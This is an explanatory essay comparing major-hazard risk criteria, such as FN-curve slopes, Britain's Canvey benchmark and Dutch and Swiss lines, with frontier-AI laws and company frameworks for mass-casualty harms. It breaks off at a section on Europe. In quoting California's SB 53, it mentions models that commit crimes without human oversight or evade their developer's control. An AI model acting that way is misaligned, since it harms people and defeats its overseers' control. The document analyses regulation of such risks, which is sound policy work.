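# Should acceptable risk thresholds for frontier AI penalize mass-casualty outcomes disproportionately?

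## Individual risk, group risk and the question for frontier AI

Safety regulators use two measures, individual risk and group risk, when a hazard threatens human life. Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills a particular person, usually a hypothetical one, such as someone who spends the whole year in a house beside a chemical plant. Group risk relates the number of people an event could kill to how often such events happen. Regulators mostly call it societal risk, and the safety consultants Burnup and Smith use the term "societal (or group) risk".

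Regulators of chemical plants, dams and other major hazards often limit both individual risk and group risk. Some set the group limit so that the permitted frequency of accidents falls faster than the death toll rises. Under such a limit, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts for more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Engineers, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it should. The dispute now matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because some of the harms that most worry its developers and regulators, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could kill many people in one event.

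### One hazard, two verdicts

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplaces and major industrial sites. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the limit on an individual's risk of death at 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For group risk, its single benchmark is that an accident killing 50 or more people should have an estimated frequency of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this on a risk at Canvey Island, on the Thames, that ministers had judged just tolerable. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines, and the benchmark applies directly only to major industrial installations.

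Now suppose that a city of a million people faces a hazard that each year has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. Each inhabitant's individual risk is 1 in a million a year, a hundredth of the limit for the public. Expected deaths (the sum of each possible outcome's death toll multiplied by that outcome's probability) come to one a year. Neither figure looks alarming for a city of that size, yet a regulator might well object to any yearly chance of losing the whole city.

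The benchmark alone doesn't rule out this hazard either. The accident kills more than 50 people, but its frequency is far below 1 in 5,000, so it passes. A limit fixed at one death toll treats the loss of 50 people and the loss of a million alike. To distinguish them, a regulator has to extend that single point into a line that sets a frequency limit for each death toll.

The line belongs on an FN curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people, against N, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Such a curve can never rise, because an accident that kills 500 people is also one that kills 50 or more. The city's curve is an extreme case: it runs flat at 1 in a million all the way from one death to a million, then drops to nothing. A criterion line is the limit that a regulator draws on the same graph. The usual form, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter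 of an engineering textbook, sets out, is

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}$$

The constant C sets the height of the line, which is the frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent alpha sets the slope. HSE's benchmark gives one point on the line, but someone still has to choose the slope. The table shows lines of slope 1 and slope 2 through that point. Its expected-deaths columns assume a hazard that has only one possible death toll and lies exactly on the line.

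| Deaths (N) | Highest yearly frequency, slope 1 | Expected deaths a year, slope 1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope 2 | Expected deaths a year, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 500 | 0.01 | 1 in 50 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 50 million | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1 in 2 trillion | 0.0000005 |

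The city now fails. Its hazard is 100 times too frequent for the line of slope 1 and two million times too frequent for the line of slope 2. (The last row is pure arithmetic. HSE never proposed its benchmark for a disaster of that size.)

At slope 1 the permitted expected deaths stay at 0.01 a year however large the accident, which is why TU Delft and most of the literature call that slope neutral. At slope 2, an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare, so the permitted expected deaths shrink tenfold each time the death toll grows tenfold. HSE itself leaned towards neutrality. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a note for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, assumed that the benchmark lies on a line of slope 1. It also told inspectors to rely on expected deaths, because research had questioned the practice of building an aversion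 to large accidents into the mathematics. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the British rule that an operator must cut a risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth.)

Slope and strictness are different things. Steepening the line from slope 1 to slope 2 about the 50-death point makes it stricter above 50 deaths and laxer below. At five deaths, slope 2 permits an accident every 50 years on average, while slope 1 permits one every 500. A regulator can also be very strict about large accidents without a steep line. If the slope stays at 1 and the whole line is made a hundred times lower, it allows 5,000 deaths at 1 in 50 million, the same as the steep line in the table. A severe limit at one large death toll is therefore no evidence of a disproportionate penalty on large accidents, because identifying the slope requires limits for at least two death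 tolls.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about group limits often slide between three claims.

One is that there should be a group limit at all. The case for it can rest on total deaths alone, regardless of whether people die together. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death through technical failure. A buyer might reasonably accept that. A country with 1,000 such cars can expect one death in a hundred years, while a country with 10 million can expect 100 deaths every year, even though the individual risk is unchanged. HSE likewise notes that low average risks can add up to an unacceptable total across a population. But a criterion line for single accidents wouldn't capture the risk from the cars, because they kill one or a few people at a time. A concern for totals therefore supports some limit on the risk to the population,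 but doesn't by itself support a limit based on the size of each accident.

Another claim is that larger accidents must be rarer. Every downward-sloping criterion line satisfies this claim, including lines that are lenient towards large accidents. At a slope of one half, for example, an accident ten times as deadly need only be about three times as rare. Much of the intuitive appeal of steep lines comes from this far weaker claim. But a steep line isn't needed to stop a regulator from allowing the same chance of losing a million people as of losing 50, because a neutral line already requires the larger disaster to be 20,000 times rarer.

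The strongest claim is that the acceptable frequency of accidents must fall faster than their death tolls rise, which means a slope above 1. Only this claim penalizes mass-casualty outcomes disproportionately. Showing that group limits are sensible, or that big accidents are worse than small ones, does not establish it, because someone who defends a slope of 1 accepts both points.

### Catastrophe aversion, neutrality and acceptance

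Isolating the disputed preference requires holding expected deaths fixed and changing only how the deaths bunch together. The economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016) do this in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* with the mean-preserving spread, a tool from the theory of financial risk. For example, a hazard might have a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing 50 deaths. Replacing those 50 deaths with a lottery that has a 1 in 10 chance of 500 deaths and a 9 in 10 chance of none gives a 1 in 50,000 chance of 500 deaths. Expected deaths stay at 0.01 a year, but the possible death tolls are further apart, so the new hazard is more catastrophic by Rheinberger and Treich's definition.

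Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out hazard, here the one that threatens 50 people. Catastrophe neutrality is indifference between the two hazards. Catastrophe acceptance is a preference for the more spread-out hazard, and serious arguments support it. Formally, one distribution of deaths is more catastrophic than another if no concave function of the death toll (a function whose graph never bends upwards) has a higher expected value under the first than under the second. This condition covers the whole range of outcomes, so a catastrophe-averse person cares about the second-worst and third-worst outcomes as well as the worst.

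Suppose the city's million inhabitants each faced a 1 in a million risk independently, as with lightning. Individual risk and expected deaths would be the same as before, but the city would lose about one person in a typical year, and the chance of losing even 50 in one year would be negligible. Rheinberger and Treich use this contrast to interpret the old question of how to weigh one accident that kills N people against N accidents that kill one each. Their definition counts only the number of deaths, not who dies, whether the victims knew one another, or what else collapses with them. An argument that large disasters also damage institutions is therefore about a separate harm, unless someone includes that harm in the weight given to the deaths.

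A criterion line matches these attitudes only roughly. The match is exact for hazards with a single possible death toll, because slope 1 allows the same expected deaths at every size. But real hazards have many possible outcomes. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 500 people and a further 9 in 50,000 chance of one that kills 50. It stays within the neutral line at every point, with 0.019 expected deaths a year. A second plant with the same expected deaths, all from accidents that kill exactly 50, exceeds the line at 50 deaths by a factor of nearly two. A "neutral" line can therefore favour a plant with a wider spread of possible death tolls over one with the same expected deaths, so the slope of a regulator's line is an imperfect guide to its ethics.

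### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A criterion line is one kind of risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm that somebody is willing to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds from two other limits in AI governance. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer's framework requires added safeguards or a halt. Training compute is easy to measure early on but is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capabilities are a better guide. Risk is what matters, but it is by far the hardest of the three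 to estimate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's framework for catastrophic risks, contains a typical capability threshold. It covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A further threshold, for novel weapons, sets the scale of harm at events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Neither threshold includes a probability. Another concerns AI that automates research, and one way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Finding that this threshold has been met is consequential but doesn't require an estimate of deaths. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared it met, based on what the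 company expects from future models.

Most AI developers use capability as a stand-in for risk, mainly because they can test it. A company can give a model hard questions about virology and score the answers. To turn the score into a frequency of deaths, it would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society would respond. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts the developers' practice with US aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) adds that the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries work where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI in open-ended use.

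Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting capability thresholds mostly ask whether a model *could* cause large-scale harm and pay little attention to how likely that is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the framework attaches no quantitative probabilities to the risks OpenAI tolerates. The framework therefore specifies the N of an FN curve, the number of casualties, but not the F, the frequency of such events.

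Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the increase in risk it causes over a stated baseline. The baseline might be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline moves. HSE's benchmark avoids this problem because it applies to the total risk from a site.

### The question and four answers to it

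A company that releases a model chooses to accept some chance of disaster, whether or not it states the probability. Companies are making these decisions now. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use explicit risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds. A developer that follows this advice and sets limits for more than one death toll is also choosing a slope.

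The choice of slope matters more for AI than for a chemical works because the possible death tolls span a much wider range. Accidents at a chemical works might kill between 50 and 5,000 people, and over that range slopes of 1 and 2 differ by a factor of 100. The disasters that people fear from AI range from thousands of deaths to billions. Suppose a regulator tolerated a 1 in 500,000 yearly chance of an AI-caused event that kills 5,000 people. For an event that kills 5 billion, the tolerated yearly chance would be 1 in 500 billion with a slope of 1, and a million times smaller with a slope of 2.

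The question for frontier AI is whether the permitted probability of a disaster should fall faster than its death toll rises. Defenders of this disproportionate penalty think that losing many people together is worse than losing the same number separately. Defenders of neutrality give every expected death the same weight, whatever the size of the event. An argument from fairness supports the opposite of a penalty, a preference for risks in which many die together, because people who share one fate end up equal. Other critics would drop all limits based on the number of deaths, including neutral ones.

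## How major-hazard regulators limit accidents that kill many people

Regulators of chemical plants, dams and reactors have had to decide how steeply the tolerable frequency of accidents should fall as the number of deaths rises, usually with little guidance from ethical theory. Britain is a good first case because its Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has explained its choices at length, and they aren't quite consistent. HSE's numerical limit gives no extra weight to deaths that occur together in a large accident, but its rule on how much operators must spend on prevention does.

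### Canvey Island and the British benchmark

HSE's benchmark comes from its studies of the industrial installations on Canvey Island. In the 1992 revision of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), HSE wrote that the studies led to safety improvements, after which it estimated the yearly chance of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000. Parliament discussed the reports. The figure reflects the risk ministers were willing to accept at that one place, not a theory of how bad large accidents are.

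Turning that decision into a limit took some interpretation. In 1991, a government advisory committee on the transport of dangerous substances read Canvey as setting a limit of 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Ten years later, HSE cited Canvey for a limit of 50 deaths at the same frequency. On a line of slope 1, that change makes the limit ten times stricter at every number of deaths. Casualties include the injured, so 1,500 casualties and 500 deaths may well describe the same accident, but it is harder to see how HSE got 50 from the same decision. People who agree on Canvey as the starting point can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about how strict the limit should be.

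The 1991 committee openly chose a slope of 1. It drew its line through the Canvey point and, as HSE reports, made "no specific adjustment for aversion to high numbers of fatalities". A parallel line a thousand times lower marked the risks the committee regarded as negligible. The screening method that HSE later gave its chemical inspectors also assumes FN curves with a slope of 1, on the grounds that past incidents support it. Past incidents show how often accidents of different sizes happen, but that is no reason to tolerate them in the same proportions.

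HSE also converted its line into a limit on a site's total expected deaths. These equal the sum of F(N) over every value of N, because an accident that kills three people appears once in F(1), once in F(2) and once in F(3). For a site whose FN curve runs along the whole line from one death to 1,000, the sum is

$$\sum_{N=1}^{1000} \frac{0.01}{N} = 0.01\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{1000}\right) \approx 0.075$$

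HSE gives the limit as 75,000, which matches this result if the unit is deaths per million years. A site can meet one form of the limit while exceeding the other. If a site's only possible accident would kill exactly 50 people, the site would stay within 0.075 expected deaths a year even with a 1 in 667 chance of that accident each year, which is more than seven times the frequency the benchmark allows.

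For nuclear power, HSE had no agreed way to add up deaths, later cancers, abandoned land and economic damage, so it picked a reference accident that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, immediately or eventually, and compared it with other disasters that Britain guarded against. The specification for the Thames Barrier, for instance, required the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred that where society has little choice about a major risk, it tolerates a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 a year and wants 1 in 5,000 or better. HSE also estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have about the same chance as the Canvey installations of killing some hundreds of people. All these comparisons concern a single broad class of "major accident", so they can help to set the height of a limit line but not how steeply it should fall as the number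 of deaths rises.

HSE describes the FN-curve method as "not without its drawbacks" but helpful "in the absence of much else". The benchmark covers what HSE calls a single major industrial activity, which can be a chemical complex, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE says the benchmark may not be valid for risks such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

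For the individual limits, by contrast, HSE chose an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers because that was roughly the highest risk that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, far below the limit. HSE justifies the upper limit on grounds of equity, since it protects each person from an excessive share of risk whatever the benefit to others. Below that limit, HSE mostly weighs costs against benefits.

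### Cost, gross disproportion and many deaths at once

A site that meets the benchmark must still satisfy the ALARP duty to keep reducing risk. The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a mine owner's duty to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take. The owner could leave the precaution out only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

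HSE's guidance on ALARP judgements treats this test as a deliberate bias towards safety. HSE measures the bias by the proportion factor, which is the cost of a precaution divided by the value of the harm it prevents. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's note for inspectors of hazardous installations, says that if a site's risk is already close to broadly acceptable, the operator can refuse a precaution only if the factor is above 1, or possibly 2. At the border of intolerable risk, the factor must be at least 10. Inspectors use their judgement for risks between these two levels.

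Suppose a plant has 0.01 expected deaths a year and a new safety system would halve that for 20 years. The system would prevent 0.1 expected deaths, worth £165,000 at the £1.65 million per death that HSE used in 2008. With a proportion factor of 2, the operator would have to install it unless it cost more than £330,000. With a factor of 10, that limit would rise to £1.65 million.

The possibility of many deaths in one accident can raise this factor. HSE wants every judgement about gross disproportion to reflect that possibility because, it says, society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to 10 accidents that kill one each. Its inspectors give extra weight to hazards such as a major explosion in a built-up area. A plant that could kill hundreds at once may therefore have to spend more on safety than another plant with the same expected deaths. HSE applies this catastrophe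 aversion to sites that it measures against a neutral line.

HSE's own research casts doubt on the reason it gives. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), an HSE official's account of its work on group risk, mentions an internal literature review that found little evidence of a public aversion to multiple deaths as such. A second study for HSE found some support for giving large accidents extra weight in the overall decision, but opinion was on balance against including that weight in the numerical estimate of risk.

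HSE follows the second study fairly closely in practice. It estimates the risk neutrally, then uses judgement to add extra weight. One advantage is that everyone can see the unweighted figure. But HSE has no formula for the proportion factor, and nobody has to state how much extra weight the deaths received, so an outsider can't work out how much aversion to catastrophe affected a given decision.

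The extra weight is probably modest compared with a steep criterion line. HSE's guidance for chemical sites mentions a suggested ceiling of 10 for the factor. If that ceiling holds, moving from the most lenient treatment to the strictest multiplies required spending by five to ten. A line of slope 2 applies a factor of 100 between 50 deaths and 5,000. Operators reach the top factor when the overall risk from their site is high, even if no single accident there would kill many people.

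To apply any of this, inspectors need to know how many people an accident could kill. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, another note for inspectors on the major chemical hazard regulations (COMAH), HSE acknowledges that operators have been reluctant to give casualty numbers because their safety reports go on a public register. HSE allows them to use bands, such as 20 to 100 or 100 to 500 deaths, but warns that an operator who expects 50 to 150 deaths may pick the lower band. Safety reports must also include accidents that are very unlikely but very deadly.

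### How far the British limit binds

O'Donnell reports that when HSE estimated group risk around some 1,400 major chemical sites in Britain, about 50 exceeded the benchmark. These sites were operating with a risk that was intolerable under HSE's published criterion. HSE's guidance for chemical sites, since withdrawn, required action on intolerable individual risk almost regardless of cost. For group risk, the guidance labelled the top region "uncomfortably high" and stated that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions where the issue was purely group risk. HSE asked operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and hoped for larger reductions when old plants reached the end of their lives.

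This policy is hard to reconcile with HSE's other guidance, which tells inspectors to consider individual and group risk separately and says that an operator must adopt a measure if either shows it to be reasonably practicable. Under this guidance, group risk alone could require a precaution. In practice, however, an operator who had reduced every neighbour's individual risk to a low level had little reason to fear enforcement on the grounds that too many neighbours could die in one accident.

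The benchmark also applies to each site separately. If all 1,400 sites ran exactly at the limit and their accidents were independent, Britain could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years. HSE faced the same problem with nuclear power. In 1988 it proposed a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of reactors. By 1992 it had decided that this was impractical, because nobody knew the risks of future designs and the government would approve stations one at a time, so it preferred a limit for each plant. The transport committee did calculate a national "scrutiny level", by multiplying the risk per tonne at Canvey by the tonnage of dangerous goods handled nationally, but it couldn't agree whether this or any other level marked the point where the national risk became intolerable.

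Planning decisions can also limit group risk by keeping people away from the hazard. HSE's *About land use planning* still endorses the aim an expert committee set decades ago, "to reduce the number of people at risk". But HSE's advice to planners starts from individual risk. HSE maps the yearly chance that a hypothetical resident receives a dangerous dose of heat, blast or toxic gas, and draws zone boundaries at 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million.

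Limits on individual risk can miss accidents that would kill many people. Each shopper in a supermarket near a hazardous plant runs a tiny risk because they are there for only an hour or so, but an accident on a busy Saturday could kill a great many of them. HSE therefore treats 100 people in a shop at peak times, or 25 in a hotel, as equivalent to ten homes. O'Donnell points out that this method counts the people in a new building but not those who already live near the plant, so a town can grow towards the hazard through a series of developments that are each acceptable.

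HSE tried to close this gap. In April 2007 it consulted on behalf of several departments, in *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, about using group risk in both site safety and planning. It then ran trials with three local authorities and seven hazardous sites. One option had three parallel guidelines on an FN curve, none of which explicitly included aversion to large accidents. O'Donnell expected the reforms to take effect in 2010 or 2011. HSE's present policy on the most worrying planning cases, in which it may ask ministers to decide instead of the local authority, has no such guideline. HSE says that its concern rises with the number of people exposed, but that it has no absolute numbers for each level of concern. The local authority normally decides, and may overrule HSE's advice after careful consideration.

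Risk assessment at the sites themselves may soon become more uniform. Since 2021, a forum of regulators and chemical companies has been working on a common guideline for assessing risks to people. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, a presentation by an HSE official and a consultant, describes a procedure in which the operator draws an FN curve for the whole site, tests it against HSE's criteria and then applies an "aversion disproportion factor" when comparing the costs and benefits of further precautions. It would thus become standard to combine a limit on group risk with extra weight for aversion when deciding how much to spend on safety. According to Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*, the forum was still consulting on the text in 2026 and expected to publish it later that year.

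### Slopes in other countries and industries

The Netherlands is the best-known user of a slope of 2. Its line for industrial sites allowed accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, those with 100 or more once in 10 million, and those with 1,000 or more once in a billion. Dutch policymakers in the late 1980s explained the square as an allowance for society's aversion to large disasters. From 2004 local authorities could allow risks above the line if they justified doing so, while the limit on individual risk for homes, 1 in a million a year, was binding. The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, dropped the line as a statutory reference value. Authorities must still take group risk into account in zones around each site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors.

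Switzerland's federal criteria for major accidents also use slope 2. They consist of two parallel lines that begin at 10 deaths. A site above the upper line must reduce its risk, and the risk from a site below the lower line is acceptable. For a site between the lines, the authority weighs the danger against the public and private interest in keeping the site open.

Hong Kong's planning guidelines set an unusual limit, with a sharp cutoff at 1,000 deaths. The line has a slope of 1, from one death at 1 in 1,000 a year to 1,000 deaths at 1 in a million, and then drops vertically to 1 in a billion. Each death therefore gets the same weight whether an accident kills 10 people or 900, but the guidelines come close to banning anything that could kill more than 1,000. Hong Kong says the drop is meant to avoid major disasters. A slope of 2 would instead increase the weight on each death gradually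 as accidents get larger.

Dam failures can kill thousands of people, yet the limits for dams are among the more lenient. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many of the large dams in the American West, uses a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year for each dam, equivalent to a slope of 1. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams, in its 2003 guidelines, also drew a line of slope 1 for existing dams, but made it flat beyond 100 deaths, at 1 in 100,000 a year. A dam failure that would kill 10,000 people is therefore allowed to be as likely as one that would kill 100, which is the opposite of a penalty on size. The committee flattened the line because engineers can't credibly show that a dam's chance of failure is much lower than 1 in 100,000 a year.

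The International Maritime Organization's guidelines for assessing ship safety also use a slope of 1, and set the height of the line according to the economic value of each type of ship. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the expected number of public casualties from a space launch to 0.0001. Under this limit, a 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000 casualties counts the same as a 1 in 10,000 chance of one, although separate rules require protection against failures that could hurt many people.

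American nuclear regulators considered a mild penalty and dropped it. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power 1.2 before multiplying by the accident's probability. An accident that killed 1,000 people would have counted as nearly 4,000 deaths. The Commission's 1986 safety goals contain no such exponent and no FN line. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to either the average nearby resident's risk of accidental death or their risk of dying from cancer. Because the goals use an average, the same limits apply to a reactor beside a city and one in open country.

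| Regime | Group limit | Slope | Yearly limit for 1,000 deaths | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK chemical sites | 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year | 1, by HSE's assumption | 1 in 100,000 | Guideline; HSE did not enforce it on group risk alone |
| Netherlands, until 2024 | 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year | 2 | 1 in a billion | Reference value that authorities could exceed with reasons |
| Switzerland | Two parallel lines from 10 deaths | 2 | A ten-thousandth of the limit for 10 deaths | Federal criteria, with discretion between the lines |
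| Hong Kong | 1 death at 1 in 1,000 a year | 1, then vertical at 1,000 deaths | 1 in a million, just below the cut-off | Planning guideline |
| US Bureau of Reclamation dams | 0.001 expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 in a million | Agency guideline |
| Existing Australian dams (2003) | 1 death at 1 in 1,000 a year | 1, then flat from 100 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | Professional guideline |
| Shipping | Depends on type of ship | 1 | Depends on type of ship | Guideline for rule-makers |
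| US nuclear plants | None; goals for individual risk only | None | None | Policy statement |
| US space launches | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch | Equivalent to 1 | 1 in 10 million per launch, for casualties | Binding rule |

Most of these regimes are neutral over at least part of their range, and only the Dutch and Swiss lines are steeper than 1 throughout. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly limits run from 1 in 100,000 in Britain, if HSE's benchmark is extended at slope 1, to 1 in a billion in the Netherlands. The steeper Dutch slope accounts for only part of this 10,000-fold gap. The Dutch line is already 100 times stricter than the British one at 10 deaths, and its slope adds another factor of 100 between 10 deaths and 1,000.

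## How AI laws and company frameworks treat mass casualties

Legislators in three American states have written a casualty figure of 50 into AI law, the same number HSE uses for chemical sites. HSE pairs its 50 deaths with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, but the state laws don't include a frequency. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to decide in advance which risks they will accept, but it doesn't set a number of deaths. The leading AI companies describe harms that range from thousands of casualties to threats to humanity's existence, but like the state laws, they don't give a probability.

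### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property losses and damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

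New York and Illinois adopted this definition almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois act was signed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's is in force for now.

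The floor counts serious injuries and deaths equally, so 51 of either would meet it. A large enough loss of property also meets it even if nobody is hurt, so an AI system that stole $1.1 billion with no human supervising it would qualify. Dividing the property threshold by the casualty threshold gives about $20 million per casualty, though none of the three laws uses that figure to convert casualties into money. New York's act excludes falls in the value of shares, which could otherwise meet the property threshold on their own.

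A high death toll alone doesn't meet the statute's definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough, but the statute requires both the harm and the conduct. If a terrorist used a model to plan an ordinary bombing that killed 300 people, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, because a human directed it and the weapon isn't one of the four listed types.

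The single-incident rule also excludes harm spread across many small incidents. Suppose a widely used model contributed to 1,000 deaths in a year, one at a time and in unconnected incidents. The law would not treat the risk as catastrophic, however foreseeable the total, because no incident would come near the floor, yet 51 deaths in one incident could qualify. A criterion line leaves out the same kind of risk, which is the kind that cars pose. California's statute doesn't define "incident", and some cases will be hard to classify. An epidemic that starts from one release and kills people for two years looks like a single incident, but a hundred copycat attacks by users of the same model probably don't.

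New York added its current casualty threshold and single-incident rule by amendment. The original State Senate bill covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amended law replaced that term with California's and specified harm from a single incident. California had also lowered its own threshold, which was more than 100 people in a State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft and more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis.

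New York's change of wording may matter more than its change of number. The new wording refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, which can be an unlikely one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A court applying that phrase to risks in advance would have excluded most of the disasters in this debate, since hardly anyone thinks that releasing a particular model will probably kill millions.

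None of the three laws prohibits a developer from releasing a model whose risk exceeds a set level. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for identifying and addressing dangerous capabilities, and must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model. It must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The casualty floor for these reports is sometimes much lower than 50, since a single injury is enough if it results from loss of control over the model or theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs.

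Illinois goes furthest by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors will check whether the company complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but the law sets no maximum risk for them to check against. New York's fines depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, however many people die.

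### A step, not a slope

A severity floor sorts outcomes into two groups. Written as a disutility function, a rule that gives the badness of N deaths, it looks like this:

$$B(N) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } N \le 50 \\ 1 & \text{if } N > 50 \end{cases}$$

The function jumps once and then stays flat. Sixty deaths and 60 million deaths both score 1.

Ranking risks by the floor therefore has an odd result. Each of the four hazards below has 0.06 expected deaths a year.

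| Deaths if the event happens | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Yearly chance of crossing the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 100 | 0.06 | None |
| 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.06 | 1 in 10 million |
| 60 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.06 | 1 in 1 billion |

Someone who is neutral about catastrophe considers all four hazards equally bad, while someone who is averse to it considers the last one the worst. A regulator who looked only at the chance of crossing the floor would rank the 60-death hazard worst, a million times worse than the one that could kill 60 million. This ranking is catastrophe-averse between 6 deaths and 60, because bunching the deaths together turns an ignored risk into a catastrophic one. Above 50 deaths, it favours a rare, enormous event over a likelier, smaller one with the same expected deaths, which is catastrophe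 acceptance. Legislators probably didn't intend this, and the three laws don't rank risks. They use the floor to decide which risks developers have to write about, and a sharp cutoff is reasonable for that purpose. It would become a problem if a later law attached a maximum probability to the same definition, because the limit would then be the same for every death toll above 50, as it is with HSE's benchmark on its own.

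The laws leave room for judgement because none of them defines a "material" risk. A court could decide that a 1 in 10 million chance of 60 deaths is immaterial but that the same chance of 60 million deaths is material. Larger events would then have to be rarer to escape the definition, which implies a slope of some kind, but not necessarily one above 1.

In their statements of purpose, the California and New York legislatures both expect developers to take due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Taken literally, proportional care is neutral, because a risk ten times as large calls for exactly ten times the care. But one word in a statement of purpose is weak evidence, and neither state defines "scale" or makes the sentence a duty that the attorney general can enforce.

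The figure of 50 may last. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2028, New York's new AI office may recommend changes to any part of the state's act. A separate New York State Senate bill, which was in committee in May 2026, would have the office write regulations for developers' frameworks and revise them as the scientific understanding of catastrophic risk changes. Those regulations could introduce several tiers of harm.

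### Europe's acceptance rule

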